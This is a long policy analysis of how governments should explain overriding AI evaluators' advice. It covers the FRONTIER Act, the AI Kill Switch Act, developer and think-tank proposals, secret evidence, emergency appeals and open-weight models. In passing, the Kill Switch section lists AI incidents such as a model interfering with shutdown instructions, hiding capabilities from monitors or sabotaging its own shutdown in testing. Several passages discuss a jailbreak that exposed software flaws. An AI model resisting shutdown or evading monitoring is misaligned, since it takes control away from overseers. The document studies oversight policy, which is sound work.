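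Only the developer can ask the department for a hearing. The bill does not limit the later court case to developers, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech might be able to challenge a final order if it met the usual rules on standing.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. Because the clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, it probably covers an informal request like the one the White House made to OpenAI. Officials could still avoid the clause fairly easily by giving a different ground. Lutnick's letter cited laws meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same.

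### Must the secretary answer an evaluator?

The bill does not require the secretary to respond to an evaluator, and most frontier developers would not have to hire a licensed evaluator. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Somewhat smaller developers must have an outside auditor check whether they follow their own safety framework. The secretary can issue an emergency order against any company that has trained a frontier model, whether or not an IVO has examined it.

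An IVO reports at least every six months on whether the developer has reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. If a model fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order". The secretary has no deadline and no duty to reply. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the referral mandatory but does not mention a reply. The transportation secretary, by contrast, has 90 days to answer the NTSB in writing.

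The public might never find out that the secretary had rejected a referral. The bill requires developers to publish redacted versions of an IVO's regular reports, but not of the urgent supplementary reports it files when its earlier conclusions no longer hold. The secretary must report to Congress twice a year on orders and hearings, but need not mention referrals that led to neither. State attorneys general can opt in to receive referrals, so they may be the outsiders most likely to notice a rejection.

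If an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, it does not have to refer the model to the secretary. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send that opinion and a summary of the main findings to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The under secretary can order further assessments but does not have to respond.

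The secretary must also consult the under secretary before imposing or lifting an emergency order, but does not need the under secretary's agreement, and the bill does not require a record of any disagreement. Since the secretary appoints the under secretary, strong public dissent seems unlikely. Section 8 does not mention CAISI.

Before making the full finding, the department must apply any relevant testing methods that the secretary has published and attach the resulting technical assessment. This duty does not apply if the secretary has published none. That creates a poor incentive, because a secretary who wants more freedom can avoid the duty by not publishing any methods.

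A secretary who wanted to stop a model that an IVO had cleared would still have trouble ignoring the favourable report. Under *Ralls*, a developer might never see a report that officials had chosen not to rely on, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer receives each IVO report at the same time as the government and could produce it at the hearing. A court reviewing the final order would then expect the department to explain why it disagreed. This comes close to requiring the secretary to give reasons for overriding a clearance, but the bill gives nobody a similar way to make the secretary give reasons for disregarding a warning.

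### Orders that depend on incidents

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and some of the listed incidents involve no harm to anyone. They include unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but also interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitoring system.

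Incidents during structured testing do not count, so if CAISI found in a test that a model sabotaged its own shutdown, the secretary could not order the company to switch the model off on that evidence alone. Evaluators therefore have no formal part in the decision, although the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

The secretary gives the reasons to Congress, in a report on the incident that covers the determination and the action ordered. The bill does not require a written explanation to the company, which could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and not answering counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit to review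 it. If the secretary did not answer the request to reconsider, the judges would have to rely on whatever record the department made when it issued the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one, so it does not require anyone to give reasons for letting a system run again.

### When a test result would bind

Third Way's memo *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) would give test results the most force. Every frontier model would need a review before release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs would decide whether a model passed. As in EU trade cases, the same body would evaluate and decide, so there would be no departure to explain.

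Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited, as reversible as possible, and transparent enough for the public to understand. The memo does not set out a right of appeal, and the kind of appeal available would depend on the evaluator. A developer could probably challenge a refusal by CAISI as an ordinary agency decision, but it is less clear whom the developer would sue if a private IVO refused.

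Sexton also criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. The bill's text supports this. IVOs assess a developer's safeguards on a regular schedule instead of clearing each launch, and the secretary "may" issue an order but never has to.

Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a set of options in its Advanced AI Framework. Under the framework, developers would engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review and state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. A government agency could have the power to act in any of four situations:

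1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one suggested safeguard, it could not restrict a model on its own assessment of the risk if a properly conducted evaluation was favourable and the developer had also found no significant risk. It could still choose to do nothing after an adverse evaluation, so it could depart from the evaluator's view only by being more lenient, as with import duties in India.

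Another safeguard would make the agency go to court for any remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency. The agency would have to justify each restriction to a judge, but it would not have to explain a decision to leave a model alone. The framework also suggests that the agency treat models with equivalent capabilities alike. A developer facing a ban could use that rule to ask why the agency had spared a rival. This is a weak check on leniency, because the framework gives only developers the right to challenge remedies.

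OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would measure capabilities and also recommend safeguards, and such recommendations are mostly missing today. But it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision under what is in effect a comply-or-explain rule, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

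If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) examines the proposal in an analysis also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank. Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory, and compares it to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). The deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, so Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would be a better default, as long as CAISI could not extend the deadline indefinitely.

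### Do the proposals treat stopping and permitting alike?

The proposals would mostly require the government to justify stopping a model, but not permitting one after an adverse evaluation. This is true of Anthropic's options, and of the FRONTIER Act if the government has never restricted the model. The Kill Switch Act would require an account only of orders that stop or limit a system, and does not address adverse evaluations.

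The clearest exception is the FRONTIER Act's rule on lifting an order. The secretary must state the basis for lifting it in writing, publish that statement with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress within seven days. If an order expires, Congress must still receive an explanation. If this law had applied when Commerce lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, the public would have learned the official reason.

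The public might not have learned why Commerce imposed the restrictions. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders and renewals but not provisional orders, and an 18-day restriction would probably have ended while still provisional. The developer and Congress would have received Commerce's reasons for imposing it, but the public would have been entitled only to an explanation of why it ended.

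The exception also has a serious limit, because it applies only after the government has issued an order. A secretary who expected a release to be hard to defend could avoid explaining it by never restricting the model.

OpenAI's blueprint reverses the usual pattern by requiring an explanation only from the developer, which must say what it did about CAISI's findings once it has received them. The government does not have to justify anything in either direction. Third Way's memo is the most even-handed, because it calls for transparency about decisions to release as well as to block, and nobody could permit a model that had failed its review. However, it does not specify what the evaluator would have to write, so its transparency principle is much less definite than the FRONTIER Act's duties.

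### The bills in the next Congress

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of both House bills would then have to reintroduce them.

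Trahan is already rewriting her proposal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

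Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of the changes described in these accounts concerns emergency orders or the secretary's response to a referral.

Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, where some members want much stricter laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of AI "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the pause would apply regardless of what evaluators found about a particular model.

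Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any of these bills would need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

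## Should governments have to justify overriding AI evaluators?

There is a good case for requiring a government to explain why it overrides an AI evaluator. It is harder to justify a duty to defer, under which the government must follow the evaluator's advice unless it can show that the evaluator's work is unreliable. Most of the common objections are strong against a duty to defer but much weaker against a duty to explain. The most serious objection to either duty is that officials may pressure evaluators to change their advice, so that there is no override to explain.

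### Explaining or deferring

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can break into hospital networks and recommends delaying its release by two months. The government wants to release it immediately because it thinks hospitals need the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. How easily the government could reject the recommendation depends on the rule for overriding evaluators.

| Rule | What the government would need to release the model now |
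|---|---|
| Duty to explain | A published reason, which can be a policy reason |
| The EU's *Pfizer* ruling | Evidence of comparable scientific quality to dispute the finding, or an explanation of why it accepts the risk |
| Duty to defer | A good reason to distrust the evaluator's work |
| Binding test result | Nothing would be enough |

In *The Parliament of the Experts*, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that on questions of fact, causation or prediction, a vote by an expert panel will on average be more accurate than the judgement of the official who runs an agency. He concluded that the agency should follow a large majority of the panel, even if it disagrees, unless it can give a valid "second-order reason", meaning a reason to doubt the panel's reliability. Under this rule, a commerce secretary could not reject a warning merely because he read the test results differently,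 but could if the panel's members had money in a rival company or had all relied on the same faulty test.

Sexton would go further for the most powerful models, since nobody could release one that failed its review.

### The case for requiring reasons

A government that approves models privately, one at a time, can easily favour its friends. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives two hypothetical examples. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expects any agency that vets AI models to be hard on companies the government dislikes, and sees a particular risk because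 people can use models to express opinions.

Developers also have little bargaining power when they negotiate separately. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a company the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. If all developers could cite a published standard, each would find it easier to resist a demand that went beyond it.

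Published reasons would make favouritism easier to detect, though they would not prevent it. If Commerce had written in June that Fable 5 was too dangerous because a jailbreak exposed certain software flaws, researchers could have looked for the same weakness in rival models. If they had found it, Commerce would have had to restrict those models too or explain the difference. This works only if the government explains its approvals as well as its restrictions, because favouritism often means leniency.

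Giving reasons can also help developers predict what the government will do. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Ball had an interest in the question because, according to The Free Press, he was joining OpenAI. But people with no such connection made similar complaints. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described important business decisions as "guided entirely by vibes", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had still not published its testing framework by mid-October.

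A single explained decision helps developers plan only if officials have to follow it in later cases or justify departing from it, as American agencies normally must.

Having to write reasons may also improve the decision. American judges use a more demanding form of scrutiny, called "hard-look review", to check whether an agency examined the evidence carefully. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* argues that this makes the best use of the different strengths of courts and agencies. The agency knows the subject, and a judge can check whether its conclusion follows from what it knows.

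In the Fable case, officials writing an explanation would have had to address Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. They may have had a good answer. According to RUSI, a group of technology and security executives asked Lutnick and Cairncross for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

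Finally, reasons help people decide whom to blame. If a model helps attackers shut down a power grid, Congress will want to know whether the testers missed the danger or officials knew about it and took the risk. If the testers missed it, Congress might give them more money or demand better methods, but if officials knew, it would want to question them. Meazell (2012) argues that courts can support congressional control by focusing on the legal requirements for agency decisions, while still recognising that the executive branch makes policy. A duty to explain fits this view because the president keeps the power to decide but cannot blame the testers for the decision.

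People can support published reasons without wanting more AI regulation. Cato opposes drug-style approval of AI models, but it considers the current informal system worse than formal licensing because its decisions are "obscure, untraceable, and essentially undisputable". It argues that the government should explain any restriction publicly and let industry and scientists criticise and appeal it. The Center for American Progress is more willing to let a president restrict a model temporarily, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law the government uses.

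Both think tanks want the government to give reasons for every restriction, whether or not an evaluator recommended it. But neither specifically asks it to explain why it allowed a release that an evaluator had warned against, so they support only part of a duty to explain departures.

### Elected officials have wider responsibilities

An evaluator can measure what a model does in a test, but a president also has to consider whether allies need the model for defence, whether a delay would help Chinese competitors, and what the delay would cost the economy. Unlike an evaluator, a president who gets the balance wrong can be voted out.

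This is a strong argument against making governments defer on questions of policy, but a poor one against making them explain their decisions, because a president who allows a release for economic reasons can say so. Even Vermeule's rule allows such choices, since it covers only facts, causes and predictions.

Officials may write "national security" or "the national interest" to avoid answering an awkward finding. The law could reduce that risk by making them state which of the evaluator's findings they accept. If officials accept every finding, everyone can see that the disagreement is about policy.

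### The science may be too immature

RUSI reports that AI companies admit their tests have limits. Many of the tests use a harmless task as a substitute for a dangerous one, and results can vary by chance or with the "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. A good score also does not establish how useful the model would be in a real operation. Sexton, who wants mandatory reviews, thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably.

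Vermeule's argument depends on several experts correcting one another's mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem is the standard mathematical support for this idea. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will add very little. A report from one institute that designed and ran its own tests therefore deserves less deference than a vote by a panel of experts who err independently.

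Governments should explain why they overrode evaluators even when the evaluators' evidence is weak, because officials can give that weakness as their reason. They could point out that the evaluators used a poor substitute task or that a different setup produced different results. The evaluators could then reply or run the test again. If the government stayed silent, they would have no reason to improve the test.

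Officials could also claim that the evidence is too technical for judges to understand. Ray (2023) answers a similar argument about courts' deference to agencies on the meaning of laws. He points out that agency experts already have to explain their knowledge to non-experts inside their own agencies, so explaining it to a court should often be practical. The same is probably true of AI tests, since testers who can brief a commerce secretary on a jailbreak can also help write a few pages about it for a judge.

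### Lawyers can write the reasons afterwards

Officials may override an evaluator for political reasons and then ask lawyers to write a respectable justification, which could make a bad decision look better than it was. Judges might not notice that this had happened. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) quotes the law professor Daniel Solove's observation that it had become "almost commonplace" for the Supreme Court to say it would defer to an official's expert judgement.

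A duty to explain can make it harder for officials to sustain invented reasons, though it cannot reveal their private motives. Officials should have to give their reasons when they make the decision, and those reasons should address particular findings in the evaluator's report. Lawyers drafting the explanation would then need facts from the testers, who would know if it misrepresented their work. A congressional committee or a later administration could also compare the explanation with the report.

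Scholars disagree about how closely judges should examine an agency's reasons. Adler notes that Vermeule and another law professor, Jacob Gersen, have argued for extremely thin review, and that some scholars think even hard-look review is not deferential enough. Vermeule has also argued that agencies should usually follow expert majorities, but a duty to defer to those majorities would be difficult to enforce in court if judges mostly left agencies alone. A duty to explain would depend less on judges, because Congress, journalists and rival developers could read the reasons even if no judge examined them closely.

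### Pressure may move to the evaluators

Officials who can freely ignore a report have little reason to interfere with it, but they have more reason to get it changed if they must publicly explain why they rejected it. Evaluators might drop a recommendation, describe clear evidence as mixed or give their real advice by telephone. They might do this without being told to, if they think an unwelcome report could lead to them losing their jobs or budget.

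American testers were vulnerable to this pressure in 2026 even though no law required the government to explain why it departed from their advice. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job.

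The following month, Commerce removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, again without explanation. The halt on publishing assessments came in June.

This shows that the testers depend on the same officials who might want to reject their advice, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result.

The best response is to protect the evaluator. Transformer described a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the centre harder to abolish quietly. The bill would also require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The head of any new department would still answer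 to the president.

A law could also require testers to send Congress a signed and dated report before the decision-maker responds, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it to fit the decision. Officials could still pressure the testers during drafting, so this would help only if the testers also had secure jobs and the freedom to disagree.

A duty to defer would increase the temptation further, because whoever controlled the report would almost control the decision. If a rule required reasons only for departures, officials could also arrange for the recommendation they wanted, follow it and explain nothing. Cato and the Center for American Progress avoid this problem by asking for reasons whenever the government restricts a model.

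### Lawsuits may make officials slow or timid

Developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball warned that every week of delay cuts into that period. If officials have to prepare each decision for a possible lawsuit, they may take longer to approve models. They may also follow a doubtful recommendation to avoid the extra paperwork of rejecting it. The same caution could leave a dangerous model that is already on sale available for longer.

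A short explanation need not cause much of this delay. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, an essay that supports some regulation of frontier models but strongly opposes the White House's approach, puts the American lead in AI at about nine months. A two-month approval process would reduce it to seven, but the lead would not keep shrinking, because companies can develop their next models while they wait. The essay also argues that the first few weeks of waiting add almost no delay, since developers have other work to finish before a launch. On those estimates, a few days spent writing reasons would matter far less than months of private bargaining.

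Congress could also require an explanation without letting people sue over every fault in it. The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations, but the same law gives accident victims no right to appeal. Under the informal approach, Anthropic lost Fable for more than two weeks and had no published standard to meet during the negotiations.

Nobody has good evidence on how much a duty to explain slows governments down or changes what they do. Measured rates of departure from evaluators' recommendations do not isolate the duty's effect. Secrecy, urgency and standing all complicate such a duty, but they are mainly problems of how to design it.

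### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the evaluator is independent of both the government and the companies whose models it tests. The White House's reported concern about Burns was plausible in principle, because an evaluator whose head favoured one developer could recommend clearing that company's models and delaying a competitor's. An official with evidence of such bias would have the kind of reason that Vermeule's rule allows. But the official should have to state the evidence, because "ties to Anthropic" could also be an excuse for removing someone who might give unwelcome advice.

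People also disagree about whether officials are disputing facts or making a value judgement. The argument over Fable involved both. One factual question was whether GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Testers could have given both models the same code and published the results.

Whether the jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable is a separate question. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that someone probably would eventually. A government cannot determine by experiment how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

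It would be reasonable to demand strong evidence from a government that disputes an evaluator's measurement, but only a clear explanation from one that accepts more or less risk than the evaluator does. This requires evaluators to separate their measurements from their judgments about acceptable risk. "The safeguards are adequate" depends on how much danger the evaluator considers acceptable, even though it sounds like a finding. An evaluator could instead report how long its staff took to get past the safeguards and what the model then did, and give its advice on release separately.

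The last dispute is whether the government should face a heavier duty to justify permitting a model or blocking one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, stronger protections or further training. An uncertain result would therefore count against release. Cato worries more about governments blocking models too readily.

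Both positions address real harms. When a government wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses money immediately, and a president can punish critics by blocking their models. A model that the government wrongly permits can injure people who had no say in the decision. An evaluator's warning usually deserves more weight than a clearance, because a test can miss a dangerous ability.

The developer of a blocked model needs a right of appeal more urgently, since a quick reversal could stop its losses. But the public needs published reasons at least as much when the government permits a model over an evaluator's objection as when it blocks one. A developer knows when the government has blocked its product and can usually draw public attention to the decision. The people whom a release endangers may never learn that an evaluator objected unless the law requires the government to tell them.

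How strong a justification a government owes should probably depend more on whether anyone can undo its decision than on which way it departs from the evaluators' recommendation. Anthropic disabled Fable for every customer in one night. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* predicted in June that such models would match Mythos within about a year. A government that ignores a warning about open weights should therefore need better evidence than one that lets a company offer a model the company can still switch off.

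## How could reasons and appeals work with secret evidence and little time?

Courts and agencies already have workable ways to handle secret evidence and emergencies. A government can publish a summary of its reasons and show the secret part to people with security clearance. It can also act first and explain within a few days. Finding someone with the legal right to challenge a release is harder. No court can undo the publication of a model's weights, so an appeal against publication is useful only if the developer has to wait before publishing.

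### Secret evidence

The simplest method is to split the explanation into a public summary and a classified annex. Trade investigators have long experience with such summaries because companies give them confidential prices and costs. Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a company that supplies confidential information must normally include a summary detailed enough for the other side to understand the substance. In American cases, the other side's lawyers can usually see the confidential figures if they agree not to show them to their clients.

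The FRONTIER Act would use both parts. Under the bill text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the commerce secretary could remove sensitive material from a published order but would have to describe the kind of material and justify removing it. The secretary would also have three days to send Congress each order and the basis for it, with a classified annex if necessary.

Officials can still make a summary so vague that it explains nothing, and readers without clearance cannot check it against the annex. Under the bill, if a developer removes too much from the public version of an evaluator's report, a participating state attorney general can ask the under secretary for AI security to review the cuts within 30 days. The bill gives nobody a similar right to question the under secretary's own cuts.

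Someone therefore has to read the annex on behalf of the person it affects. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases that relied on intelligence. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person in a closed hearing. The advocate normally cannot discuss the evidence with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

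The ban on discussing the evidence would be a particular problem in AI cases. A lawyer who reads about a jailbreak cannot tell whether it also works on rival models, and the developer's engineers are best able to answer that question. The government could show the technique to engineers with security clearance. This may often be possible, since Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. This option would not help a small developer with no cleared staff.

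A government can also give its secret reasons to a legislative committee. Members of Congress regularly receive classified briefings, but they may be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff.

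Under the FRONTIER Act, the annex would go to the commerce and judiciary committees and their House counterparts, but not to the intelligence committees, which handle such material most often. A single AI committee with cleared technical staff would probably handle it better. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

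Governments may also need secret evidence less often than they claim. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The government had filed classified evidence, but the Court relied only on the public record. The case is only partial evidence that a government could publicly explain an urgent order to one company, because it concerned an act of Congress with a long public history.

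### Acting before explaining

Aviation law has a good model for emergencies. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it decides that safety requires it. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. If the board finds no emergency, the holder can fly again while the appeal continues.

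Pilots' cases often depend on a few facts, such as whether someone falsified a maintenance record. A frontier model is harder to judge in five days, but that may be enough time to answer narrower questions, such as whether officials have any technical evidence and whether a smaller restriction would do.

Automatic expiry protects people from an official who acts and then never explains, but it offers less protection when renewal is easy. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Under American law such emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents of both parties have renewed this one for more than four decades.

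The FRONTIER Act is stricter because the secretary would need new facts for a second provisional order and a new finding to renew a final one. If the developer asks for a hearing, the provisional order could also end early, seven days after the secretary's decision, unless a final order has replaced it. But a secretary with weak evidence could keep renewing a final order until a judge stopped it.

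If officials are allowed to explain a decision later, they need to record their reasons on the day they make it. Otherwise, they could restrict a model on a hunch and look for evidence afterwards. They could write a dated, half-page note before the order goes out, which a judge could then compare with the full explanation.

Releases can be urgent too, for example if hospitals need a model to find security flaws that attackers are already using. In federal contracting, when a losing bidder promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office, the agency usually has to stop work on the contract for up to 100 days. It can continue if a senior official states in writing that the matter is urgent or that continuing is in the country's best interests. A government could use the same rule to release a model before an appeal ends, but it would have to explain in writing why waiting would be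 worse.

### How much time does an appeal have?

An appeal over a frontier model has to end within weeks to be of much use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to lead it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks.

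| Event or rule | Time |
|---|---|
| Restriction on Fable 5 | 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act: hearing and decision on a provisional order | Up to 40 days |
| FRONTIER Act: provisional order | Up to 45 days |
| Median lead on Epoch AI's index | About 49 days |
| NTSB decision on an emergency aviation appeal | Up to 60 days |
| Choline chloride: from the ministry's refusal to the tribunal's ruling | 317 days |
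| Choline chloride: from the investigator's findings to the ruling | About 14 months |

If a court took as long as it did in the choline chloride case, the lead on the index would change about six times between the government's decision and the ruling. That ruling only sent the matter back for another decision. A five-year import duty can still be worth having after a year in court, but an AI model would be outdated by the time its developer won the right to sell it.

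The seven-week figure is only a rough guide to what a developer loses. A model can stay profitable after a rival overtakes it, and Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Fable 5 never led the index. It scored 161.0 at launch, behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3.

The Fable 5 restriction was shorter than every legal deadline in the table, so under the FRONTIER Act it would have ended before the secretary had to make a full written finding. Mark and Scher, who favour government approval of models, also warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

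Delay also affects a restriction's value to the public. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If that gap holds, blocking a closed model for eight weeks would give defenders about half the time before a comparable model became free to download. The analysis uses an index of general ability, so the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller.

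### Who could challenge a release?

A developer can easily show how blocking a release harms it. If the government allows a release, the law would have to choose someone to represent people who do not yet know they are in danger.

The evaluator is an obvious candidate to bring an appeal because it knows the evidence and wrote the advice. Canada tried this arrangement with government records. When an official refused to release a document, the Information Commissioner could investigate and recommend disclosure. If the government still refused, the commissioner could take the case to the Federal Court with the requester's consent. The commissioner sought Prime Minister Jean Chrétien's agendas this way and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011, more than seven years after Chrétien had left office. Canada has since given the commissioner power to issue binding orders.

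The Canadian commissioner reports to Parliament, but CAISSI (formerly CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff could hardly sue the commerce secretary. The private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act have a different conflict, because developers hire them and would probably not rehire one that sued to stop a release. The bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, unless someone proved willful misconduct. They would therefore have little legal reason to press a warning after sending it to the secretary.

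Legislators are politically independent, but American courts usually refuse to hear their lawsuits. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law that let the president cancel individual spending items, because they had suffered no personal injury. Legislators would also be tempted to bring cases for publicity, especially before an election.

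A public advocate is the most promising choice. Many American states have an office that represents households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. It can hire experts, question the company's figures and appeal against the regulator's decision. A similar office could do the same for people whom an AI release might harm. The government would still control the office's budget and often appoint its head, so the head would need a fixed term and the office would need some protection from budget cuts.

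Congress cannot simply give such an advocate access to the federal courts, because the Constitution requires a real injury. Congress could instead create an administrative tribunal to hear the advocate's appeals, since the injury requirement does not apply to such tribunals. The tribunal would be weak if the president could fire its members for ruling against him.

A duty to publish reasons could also help people without an advocate. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue an election agency because its decision had denied them information that they believed the law required a lobbying group to disclose. Congress could require the government to publish its reasons for releasing a model after a warning. Someone who needed those reasons, such as a hospital planning its defences, might then be able to sue for them, though winning would not stop the release.

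Some opponents of frontier AI have sued the companies instead. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a suit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI over the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. Such a suit avoids the question of whether the government owed anyone an explanation, but it asks a judge to assess the danger, possibly without the government's test results.

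### What could a tribunal order?

A tribunal that finds a decision unlawful can send it back to officials, suspend it while they reconsider, or replace it. Sending it back works best when the government gave poor reasons or none, because officials may still have a good case. But if the tribunal leaves the decision in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit did with the EPA's limit on fine particles, the challenger gains nothing until officials decide again.

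Suspension gives faster relief. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, a tribunal can order the developer to cut off access or allow it to restore access, and either might take a day. Substitution is the quickest way to end a dispute, but it suits factual questions better than political ones. A tribunal with technical members could find that a jailbreak works equally well on rival models, but it would have much less claim to decide how much risk the country should accept in exchange for better defences.

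None of these orders can recall weights that people have downloaded. Users can run a copy without the developer's help, pass it on and, as Mark and Scher point out, retrain it for harmful purposes. The same problem arose with much smaller files in 2013, when the US State Department used export-control rules to make the company Defense Distributed take down plans for a 3D-printed gun. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

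The company sued and asked to repost its files while the case continued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the government later won, while waiting would only delay the company if it won. The same reasoning supports a pause before a developer publishes the weights of a model that evaluators have warned about.

Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to the model, to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of it, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to them who had downloaded the weights before the order would usually be free to keep using them.

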